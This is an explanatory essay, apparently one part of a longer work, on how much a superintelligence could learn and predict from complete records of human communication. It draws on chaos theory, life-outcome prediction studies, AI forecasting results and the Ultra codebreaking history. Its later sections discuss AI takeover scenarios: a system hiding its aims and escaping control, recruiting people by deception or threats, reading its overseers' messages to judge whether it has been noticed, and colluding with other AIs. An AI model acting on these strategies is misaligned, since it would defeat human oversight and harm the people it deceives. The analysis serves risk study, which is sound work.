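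An agency can also intercept a secret and not believe it. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, Israeli military intelligence knew that both armies were massing near the front lines and that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, on October 5 it intercepted a message in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said the families were leaving because Egypt and Syria were about to go to war. But the agency's leaders were convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. They took the Egyptian buildup for an exercise, as Egypt intended, and still rated war as unlikely. The head of the agency held the message back until the next morning, and the attack began that afternoon.

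A superintelligence might well have foreseen the October 1973 attack on Israel, since the evidence was available and Israeli analysts missed it mainly because of a fixed idea. But similar warnings had put Israel on alert that spring, and no attack came. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, could still postpone the war then, so even a perfect reader of the spring messages could have given only a probability of attack.

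### Records that mislead

Many records are false because someone benefits from the falsehood. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported enormous quantities of cotton that did not exist. Farms were under pressure to meet their targets, and managers farther along the supply chain took bribes to confirm deliveries that never arrived. The planners in Moscow had plenty of paperwork, and much of it matched because people at different stages had falsified their records to agree.

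People also bluff in private messages. A company that expects a leak may email its own staff that it won't pay more than $40 million for a deal when it would pay $50 million. An observer that took the email at face value would underestimate the company's limit by $10 million.

Other records mislead without anyone intending it. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from what people searched for, but many of those searches were not evidence of flu. In the winter of 2012–13, it predicted about twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as US health authorities recorded. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, attributes Google Flu Trends' poor predictions partly to advertisements that influenced what people searched for and partly to changes in Google's own software.

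Text written by software can also mislead an observer. If a manager asks an assistant to draft a warm note to an employee, an observer can learn little from the note about what the manager thinks of that employee. The assistant may also insert a wrong date, which other people's assistants then copy into summaries and calendars. The observer would find the date in a dozen places, all because of one mistake.

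People behave differently when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by a fifth or more after the Snowden disclosures in June 2013. The articles were legal to read, and interest in terrorism had probably not dropped that much in a few weeks. A superintelligence that monitored people secretly would not cause this kind of change itself, but its records would still come from people already careful about what their employers, governments and families might see.

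### Checking one record against another

A capable reader could check records against each other instead of trusting any single one. For example, it could compare an importer's declared cargo with the exporter's invoice, the ship's weight and the trucks that left the port. Lying consistently across all of these records is difficult, especially when they belong to different companies.

Independent evidence can expose a government's false figures. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared official economic growth with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 3 percent would be reported as about 4 percent. The method works on average over many countries and years, but it cannot prove that a particular government lied in a particular year, because lights also change for other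 reasons.

How much cross-checking helps depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a bank is in trouble, and then reads three reports saying that it is. Each report is four times as likely to appear if the bank really is in trouble. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to

(1/9) × 4 × 4 × 4 ≈ 7.1 to 1,

which is a probability of about 88 percent. If two of the writers simply copied the other one, the three reports count as one, and the probability is only about 31 percent. A superintelligence would be good at spotting copied wording, but two people who heard the same rumor over lunch might describe it quite differently.

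A skilled deceiver can also control several sources that seem independent. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in southeast England that appeared to be preparing to invade near Calais. They broadcast fake radio traffic for it, displayed dummy landing craft, and had double agents send supporting reports to Germany. When German analysts checked the agents' reports against the radio traffic, the two matched because the Allies had produced both. Germany kept large forces near Calais for weeks after the real invasion.

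A superintelligence that could communicate with people could fill some gaps by asking. If it wanted to know how much usable grain was in a warehouse, it could pose as a buyer and request a quote, or pay someone to look. This would go beyond passive monitoring and might reveal what the system was interested in. The owner might also lie.

Cross-checking cannot help much when a fact leaves only one trace. Suppose the woman with the kidney diagnosis writes to her brother that she isn't worried. The hospital's records can confirm that she is ill, and her phone may show that she was awake at three in the morning, but neither would show whether she was awake because she was frightened or because she had drunk too much coffee.

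## Would complete records let it predict what people do?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the exact state of everything in the universe at one instant. If it could analyze all this, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present" to it.

A superintelligence with complete records of the internet would know far less than Laplace's intelligence. It might have every message a woman had ever sent but know almost nothing about the physical state of her brain. Laplace's claim still matters because it implies that better data and more intelligence would always let someone predict further ahead.

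### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, answer Laplace with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Even if exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, nobody can measure anything exactly.

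A short formula gives the forecast horizon, which is how long a forecast stays useful:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Here T is the horizon, δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. The symbol ln means the natural logarithm. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, which makes λ about 0.46 per day, and the first error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate. Then

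T = ln(1,000) / 0.46 ≈ 15 days.

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000, so instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten doublings, or 15 days.

Greater intelligence cannot remove this limit, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement and some error always remains. If a forecaster measured everything to within the width of an atom and could tolerate an error of one kilometer in a storm's position, the formula would give a horizon of about 65 days. The true figure would be lower, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones.

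Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when a location's historical averages predict the weather better. That limit can move a little. GenCast, an AI model that Google DeepMind published in 2024, beat the leading conventional system on forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

They also accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Lagos on a particular day next June, but June is reliably wet there. In some systems, though, the statistics change unpredictably.

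It is less clear how far the argument applies to people. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain behave chaotically in some conditions but not others, and nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable.

But people also arrange much of their lives to cancel out small disturbances. A commuter who oversleeps by ten minutes hurries and is still at her desk at nine. In such cases, errors in the forecast shrink with time, so chaos doesn't limit it. The same delay might still have a large effect if it puts her on a different train, where she meets her future husband.

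### Where people will be

Daily movements are the best case for prediction. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. From the regularity of each person's movements, they calculated that a perfect algorithm could correctly predict someone's location in the next hour up to 93 percent of the time on average. No program had reached that limit.

Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. If someone changes location four times a day, a program that always guesses "the same place as an hour ago" will be right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83 percent of the time, without ever predicting a move. Andrea Cuttone, Sune Lehmann and Marta González found in 2018 that predicting the next place someone goes is much harder. About 20 to 25 percent of moves were to places the person had not visited before in the data. An observer with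 complete phone records could therefore predict with confidence where most people will be at three on Tuesday morning, but would do much worse when someone does something unusual.

### How lives turn out

Researchers have been much less successful at predicting lives years ahead. In the Fragile Families Challenge (run in 2017, with results published in 2020), 160 teams tried to predict how families in a long-running American study would be doing when the child was 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

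The organizers scored predictions with R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A formula with just four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the winners.

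Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Suppose many children have identical records at age nine, and at 15 half of them have a grade average of 2.0 and half have 3.0. The best possible prediction for all of them is 2.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25. If an algorithm predicts 2.7 instead, it adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.29. A more intelligent system could remove the 0.04, but it would need different data to reduce the 0.25.

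The interviews suggest that better records might remove some of the irreducible error, but not all of it. One girl had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. The best algorithm had predicted a grade average of 2.71 for the girl, but her actual average was 1.25. An observer that had read the family's messages would probably have known about the fights. But another girl, whom the researchers call Bella, struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. These events happened after the researchers had collected the data for the predictions, and even perfect records from when she was nine might have given no sign of them.

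A system that kept monitoring would have learned of the death when it happened and could have revised its forecast. Continuous monitoring helps by shortening the time between the latest data and the outcome, but it would not have let anyone foresee Bella's difficulties six years ahead.

Complete records would not eliminate learning error either. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts about each person give more possible combinations than there are people alive. Even a system with everyone's records would therefore rarely find many people who matched on everything relevant, and it would have to work out which differences mattered.

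### Newer models and larger datasets

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far on the same American families, found little improvement. It covered 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Most of the most predictable outcomes were stable, such as height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent (0.63). For the median outcome, the procedure improved R² by only 0.01 over a model with a single variable.

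Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families in their sample and did not test the newest kinds of model. Studies of whole countries have far more people to learn from. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) introduced life2vec, a model that processes the events in a life much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. It used day-by-day records of health, work, income and address for about 6 million Danes. When predicting which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years, life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, which was 11 percent better than the older methods.

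A Dutch contest asked researchers to predict who would have a child in the next three years. According to *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), the organizers supplied government data on all 5.9 million residents aged 18 to 45, including taxes, jobs and housing but not medical treatment. They also supplied a much smaller survey. Sivak and Stulp (2026) report in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* that even the best models fell short of the limit that chance in conception and pregnancy puts on accuracy. The survey gave slightly better predictions than the government data, largely because it asked people about their plans for children, as Cantrell and colleagues note. Combining the two helped only a little.

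The newest approach starts with a language model that has learned a good deal about human lives from text. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted one to the histories of about 65,000 Germans. They cut each history off at a random point and had the model predict the next event, such as a marriage, a job change or a diagnosis.

| Method | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
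| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Best older method | 58.2% | 15.0% |

The new model was only slightly better at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when it would happen. Some events were easy to predict; for example, almost everyone who starts military service later finishes it. When Liu and colleagues had the model predict when a particular future event would happen, it was off by an average of 4.2 years.

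None of these studies included private messages, searches or recordings, so they do not show how well a superintelligence with complete records would predict what people do. The Dutch result suggests that such records would improve its predictions somewhat, because people discuss their plans for children in messages that tax offices don't see. But a couple's messages could not reveal whether they would conceive, or whether they would still be together in three years.

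Groups are much easier to predict than individuals. If a million customers each have a 30 percent chance of buying a product, and they decide independently, total sales will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 300,000, even though the seller can't say who will buy. When people influence one another, as in a bank run or a fad, the total can be far from the average. A superintelligence might therefore forecast an ordinary month in an economy very well and still miss a crisis.

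### AI and expert forecasters

Questions about elections, wars and interest rates allow a direct comparison between AI and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 50 points to someone who assigns every event a 50 percent chance and 100 to someone who is always certain and always right. In October 2026 the typical superforecaster had 68.9 points and the best specialized AI systems had 68.8, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Ordinary people averaged 62.8.

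The human scores date from 2024, and people and AI systems answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they usually do better in teams.

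Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the possibility that AI systems are partly copying prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. For some questions, ForecastBench shows them the current market price, and an older model's forecasts matched those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that by August 11 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the prices they were shown.

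*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest head-to-head contest, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. This contest avoids the problem of old human scores.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
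| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

AI has therefore roughly caught up with expert forecasters on questions of this kind. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), mainly because an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic.

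The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think most of the remaining error is due to chance. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes their prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and writes that he has found no decisive refutation. He expects it to be clear within about two years whether they are right. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a superintelligence using public information would be only slightly better than today's best forecasters at predicting elections.

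Private records could still give it a large advantage over contestants, who mostly have to rely on public information. A system asked whether a minister will resign by Friday might find the resignation letter in the minister's files. If the minister had not decided yet, the question would be what intelligence analysts call a mystery, and the files would help much less.

Forecasters also struggle when the world changes in ways that past data do not cover. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, that year, and AI went on to solve one. A single miss like this would prove little, but Alexander describes a pattern over several years. A superintelligence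 would probably cause many more such surprises.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change what it predicts. Suppose 8,000 drivers will use a bridge this evening if nobody publishes a forecast. If a traffic service announces that 8,000 are coming, the announcement makes the forecast wrong, because many drivers choose another route and only 5,000 arrive.

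In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast can still exist. The forecaster has to allow for the public's reaction. Suppose that when the service announces p drivers, the number who actually come is

9,000 − 0.5p.

The service needs a forecast that equals the result, so it solves p = 9,000 − 0.5p and gets 6,000. If it announces 6,000, then 6,000 drivers come.

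Their proof requires the outcome to stay within fixed limits and to change smoothly with the forecast. In the bridge example, a forecast of zero would be too low and a forecast of 9,000 would be too high. If the number of drivers changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast in between must equal the number who come. But suppose every driver uses the same app, which sends them all to the bridge when the forecast is below 5,000 and sends them all elsewhere when it is 5,000 or more. Then either 9,000 drivers come or none do, and no public forecast can be correct.

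The result also shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, which may be harder to learn than what they would have done without it.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it announces that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. The system would then be choosing the outcome as well as predicting it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there".

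A superintelligence could keep its forecasts secret, but acting on them would still change events. One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

### Steering instead of predicting

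Critics of Heninger and Johnson mostly accept the mathematics of chaos, but doubt that it would limit a superintelligence much. One reply is that an agent can steer a system it cannot forecast. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it where the flippers control it. If forecast errors double every 1.5 days, they grow a thousandfold in 15 days but only about 1.6-fold in one. An agent that could check and correct such a system every day would not need a 15-day forecast.

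Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet.

To steer people, the superintelligence would have to stay in contact with them, so it couldn't reach someone who spent a week away from all devices. Other people would be steering too, and could correct for what it did. Steering would also involve much more than passive monitoring.

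Above all, the agent has to know what its own actions would cause. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Even a correct answer may not reveal a cause. If the economy usually does badly after the opposition wins an election, the opposition may be harming the economy, or voters may be turning to it because the economy is already in trouble. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, but they can't do this with a country.

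Critics also point out that an intelligent agent would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. For example, a company that cannot predict storms can send its goods by two routes. If each route has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, both will fail only 1 percent of the time.

A system could be far more capable than any person without being omniscient. Heninger and Johnson show that performance on some tasks has a limit, but that limit may be far above human ability. They accept that intelligence remains useful in a chaotic world.

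Despite these replies, the chaos argument still holds against Laplace. A system that only watches cannot make detailed long-range forecasts of anything chaotic, however complete its records. This rules out complete knowledge of the future, though how much of human life is chaotic in this sense remains uncertain.

The argument is a much weaker reason to expect that a superintelligence would have little power over people. Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictable people might be harder to manipulate, and this may be true of precise, long-term control over one person. But a fraudster who sends a million messages will find about 100 victims if one recipient in 10,000 is fooled, without needing to predict who will reply.

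## How much would it need to know to be dangerous?

A fraudster can fool 100 people out of a million while knowing almost nothing about any of them. Most accounts of how an AI might take power also assume far less than near-total knowledge. In these accounts, the AI learns a lot about a few people and machines, and some steps require no knowledge of human affairs.

### What accounts of a takeover assume

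The table lists Bostrom's six superpowers and the uses *Superintelligence 8* gives for them. The guide does not discuss how much a system would need to know to use each one, so the last column is a judgment based on those uses.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Knowledge of human affairs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Almost none |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Almost none for the science, some about suppliers |
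| Economic productivity | Earning money | Prices and what customers want, mostly public |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware and money, escaping control | The software on chosen machines |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, escaping control | A few people in detail, or many people roughly |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | What likely opponents can do and whether they suspect anything |

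None of the six requires wide surveillance, although a system that wanted to sway a whole electorate would benefit from it.

In Bostrom's scenario, a system first improves itself, then prepares in secret and finally acts openly. While it prepares, it pretends to be harmless and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It would have to know what its overseers look for, but it could ignore nearly everyone else. Wide surveillance might matter more once it acted openly, because it might have to find people who resisted. But Bostrom suggests that it might kill humans as soon as it acts openly, and it would not have to identify them if its weapon reached everyone. By contrast, the plan in the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum post on human extinction begins with tracking everyone on Earth.

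The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. In a review quoted in the reading guide, he points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without bringing such a gain in power. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. If Davis is right, even a system that knew a great deal might not be able to do much with that knowledge.

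Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AIs could be dangerous without superpowers. He imagines that around 2036 developers build a system that can do anything a remote worker can. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and recruit people through deception, threats or promises. Those people could rent servers and buy property where the AIs would be safe from shutdown. The copies might also exploit security holes in their own company's servers to appear to be working normally.

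None of this requires monitoring the public, but recruiting would be much safer for the system if it knew something about the people it approached. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help, and one in 100 would report the approach. If the system asked people at random, it would have to ask about 1,000 to find one ally, and about ten of them would report it. If it used private messages to find people with large debts or a grudge against their employer, and one in 20 of them agreed, it would have to ask only about 20, and probably nobody would report it.

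Infiltrating computer systems worldwide comes closest to near-total knowledge, but Karnofsky offers it as only one of several possible ways for AIs to defeat humanity, along with developing weapons and making a deal with a government. He also assumes that the AIs want to do this and coordinate with one another, and he leaves the case for that to other essays.

### What the Allies gained from reading Enigma

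During the Second World War, Britain and its allies secretly read much of Germany's military traffic for years, so historians can compare what the Allies knew with how much it helped them. German forces enciphered many of their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose turning wheels changed the cipher alphabet with every letter. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England, building on Polish work from the 1930s, broke many of these ciphers. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

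Harry Hinsley, a historian who had worked at Bletchley, wrote in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that Bletchley eventually decrypted 90,000 messages a month from Enigma and a more complex German machine. He added that its staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944.

*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) explains that the codebreakers still saw only part of what the Germans told one another. Radio carried 12 percent of German military messages in 1940 and 29 percent in 1943. The rest went by telephone or teleprinter, which Bletchley could not intercept. Beesly, a former deputy chief of the British navy's submarine tracking room, noted that decrypts revealed nothing about the German submarine commander's discussions with his staff unless he radioed the results to his submarines. Bletchley also never broke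 some of the German navy's ciphers.

Delays mattered too. The Germans changed the cipher settings every day, and Beesly said that intelligence more than 48 hours old was often useful only as background. In the first five months of 1943, the delay in reading U-boat messages ranged from zero to ten days. The table gives figures from the historian Jürgen Rohwer on how many North Atlantic convoys the U-boats found.

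| Period | State of decryption | Share of convoys found |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Bletchley read messages almost at once | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | Bletchley could not read the U-boat cipher until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Bletchley often read messages almost at once | 20% |

There were only slightly more U-boats on the route in late 1942 than a year earlier, so their number explains little of the increase. German codebreakers were reading more of the Allies' convoy signals by then, which probably explains some of it. In January 1943 the share fell even though there were many more U-boats.

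Good intelligence did not always prevent losses. In October 1941 the Allies rerouted convoy SC 48 around U-boats whose positions they knew fairly well, but another U-boat met it by chance and called in others, and together they sank nine ships. According to Hinsley's lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), the British lost Crete in May 1941 despite having full details of the German plan of attack, although the warning helped them inflict heavy losses on the Germans.

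At other times a single fact was enough. On June 10, 1944, four days after the Normandy landings, decrypts revealed the location of the headquarters of Germany's armored striking force. Allied aircraft destroyed it the same day. Hinsley says this ended German hopes of splitting the Allied bridgehead with a concentrated counterattack.

The Allies also had to use Ultra without revealing it. Before attacking a supply ship in the Mediterranean, they arranged for an aircraft or submarine to sight it and send a radio report that the enemy would intercept. As a result, Hinsley said, the Germans and Italians thought Britain had 400 submarines there when it had 25. In the Atlantic, the British spread a false story that they had radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. German officials investigated whether Enigma was secure and concluded that it was. A superintelligence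 that acted on stolen secrets would face the same problem, because a long run of uncanny successes would make people suspicious.

Historians disagree about how much difference Ultra made. Hinsley estimated in 1993 that it shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He reasoned that without it the Allies would have lost far more ships and probably Egypt, and could not have invaded Normandy before 1946. He left out the atomic bomb as too speculative, though he thought there was a good chance that the United States would have used one to end the war with Germany in August 1945. In that case, the war in Europe would have lasted only about three months longer than it did.

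Keegan (2007) argues in *The Battle of the Atlantic* that the Allies could have won that battle without the codebreakers. He cites the historian Clay Blair's finding that U-boats sank only 272 ships in 43,526 transatlantic convoy sailings, or about 0.6 percent. But that average includes long periods when the Allies were using Ultra to steer convoys out of danger, so it does not show how many ships would have survived without it. John Ferris, who wrote an official history of GCHQ, says in the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* that "intelligence never wins a war on its own", and he thinks the British public overrates Bletchley.

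Hinsley thought the Allies would eventually have won without Ultra. Ultra helped them as much as it did because they already had ships, aircraft and armies to act on it. A superintelligence with equally good information but no money, allies or machines under its control would gain much less.

### Which facts would be most useful?

For a system trying to take power, the people who could stop it would probably be the easiest thing to learn about. They might include a few executives, the engineers who can shut down its servers, staff at a cloud company and some officials. Many of them list their jobs online, and company documents show who has authority over what. Suppose there are 500 of them, and each produces 50,000 tokens of messages and meeting transcripts a day. At $2 per million tokens, reading everything would cost $50 a day, compared with about $154 million for the whole world's chat,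 email and calls. Getting access would be the hard part, since their accounts are likely to be unusually well protected.

It would be harder for the system to find out whether anyone had noticed it, because suspicious staff might stop discussing it anywhere it could read. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the security team has noticed it. It then reads the team's messages and finds nothing. If a team that had noticed would mention it there 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to

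(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

But if the team suspects that its messages are not private, and would mention the system in them just 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. Overseers could therefore keep the system uncertain with little effort by meeting in person and leaving their phones outside.

Some official plans would be easier to learn than others. Governments publish draft laws and budgets, and ordinary email contains many routine plans. Officials are more likely to keep emergency plans on classified networks or discuss them only in person, and nobody can intercept a decision that officials have not yet made. Plans also go out of date. During a convoy battle in September 1943, Bletchley took five days to decrypt some German orders, but the Germans had changed them after two. Rohwer says the countermeasures based on the decrypts failed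 completely.

Information that moves markets is easier to obtain, because there are many sources and a system would need only a few. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into companies that distribute press releases and stole more than 100,000 announcements before publication. US regulators said traders made more than $100 million using them. The hackers needed only to know some companies' results a few hours early, not to understand the whole economy. However, a system that kept making well-timed trades would attract regulators' attention.

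### Reasons not to watch everyone

A system that needed to know about only 500 people would have good reason not to break into a million organizations, since every extra break-in adds to the risk of discovery. Wide monitoring would also use computing power that the system could put to other uses.

Defenders could also use AI to look for signs of an eavesdropper, such as an account that opens far more files than its owner usually does. They could plant false documents and see whether anyone acted on them. In 1943 the Allies confirmed that the Germans were reading their convoy code when Bletchley decrypted a German signal that mentioned what they had learned from it. The Allies changed the code, and from June the Germans learned little of value from it.

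Rival AI systems might also protect data. If several companies each had a superintelligence guarding its customers' records, none could easily read the others'. Karnofsky doubts that such a balance of power would protect people if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. A system guarding one company's records could then share them with the others. It is uncertain whether separately trained systems would cooperate in this way. Each would have to trust the others not to report its offer, and the companies could try to encourage reporting by rewarding it.

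### When people control the system

A government or company could gain the same knowledge from a superintelligence that followed every order, and in some ways more easily than a system acting alone could. A government could order carriers to hand over traffic, and a cloud company could search its own archives. Neither would have to hide the system from the people running its servers. Amodei warns about this kind of use when he describes a state that reads all the world's electronic communications.

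In *AI-enabled coups*, a report published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, AI systems could have secret loyalties, and a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategic planning and hacking.

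*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. The Stasi needed informants and clerks, any of whom might have refused an order or warned a friend. A loyal system that could read everything would make most of those people unnecessary.

Rulers would also have more use for wide surveillance than an AI planning a takeover would. Seizing power might require knowing about only a few hundred people, but rulers who wanted to keep it would have to find opponents nobody had identified yet, who could be anyone. Rulers might also care less about mistakes. If software wrongly flagged a million people as disloyal, a government could deny them all passports without having to prove anything.

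Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Sharing would make it harder for one group to gain a decisive advantage, but it would give more organizations the means to monitor people unless the recipients also faced limits on how they used the systems.

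Surveillance could also do great harm without a coup. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. One of those harms is mass surveillance, which can destroy privacy and trust in institutions. This path does not require any one system to know almost everything. A dozen governments and companies could do this kind of damage even if each watched only its own citizens or customers and made many mistakes.
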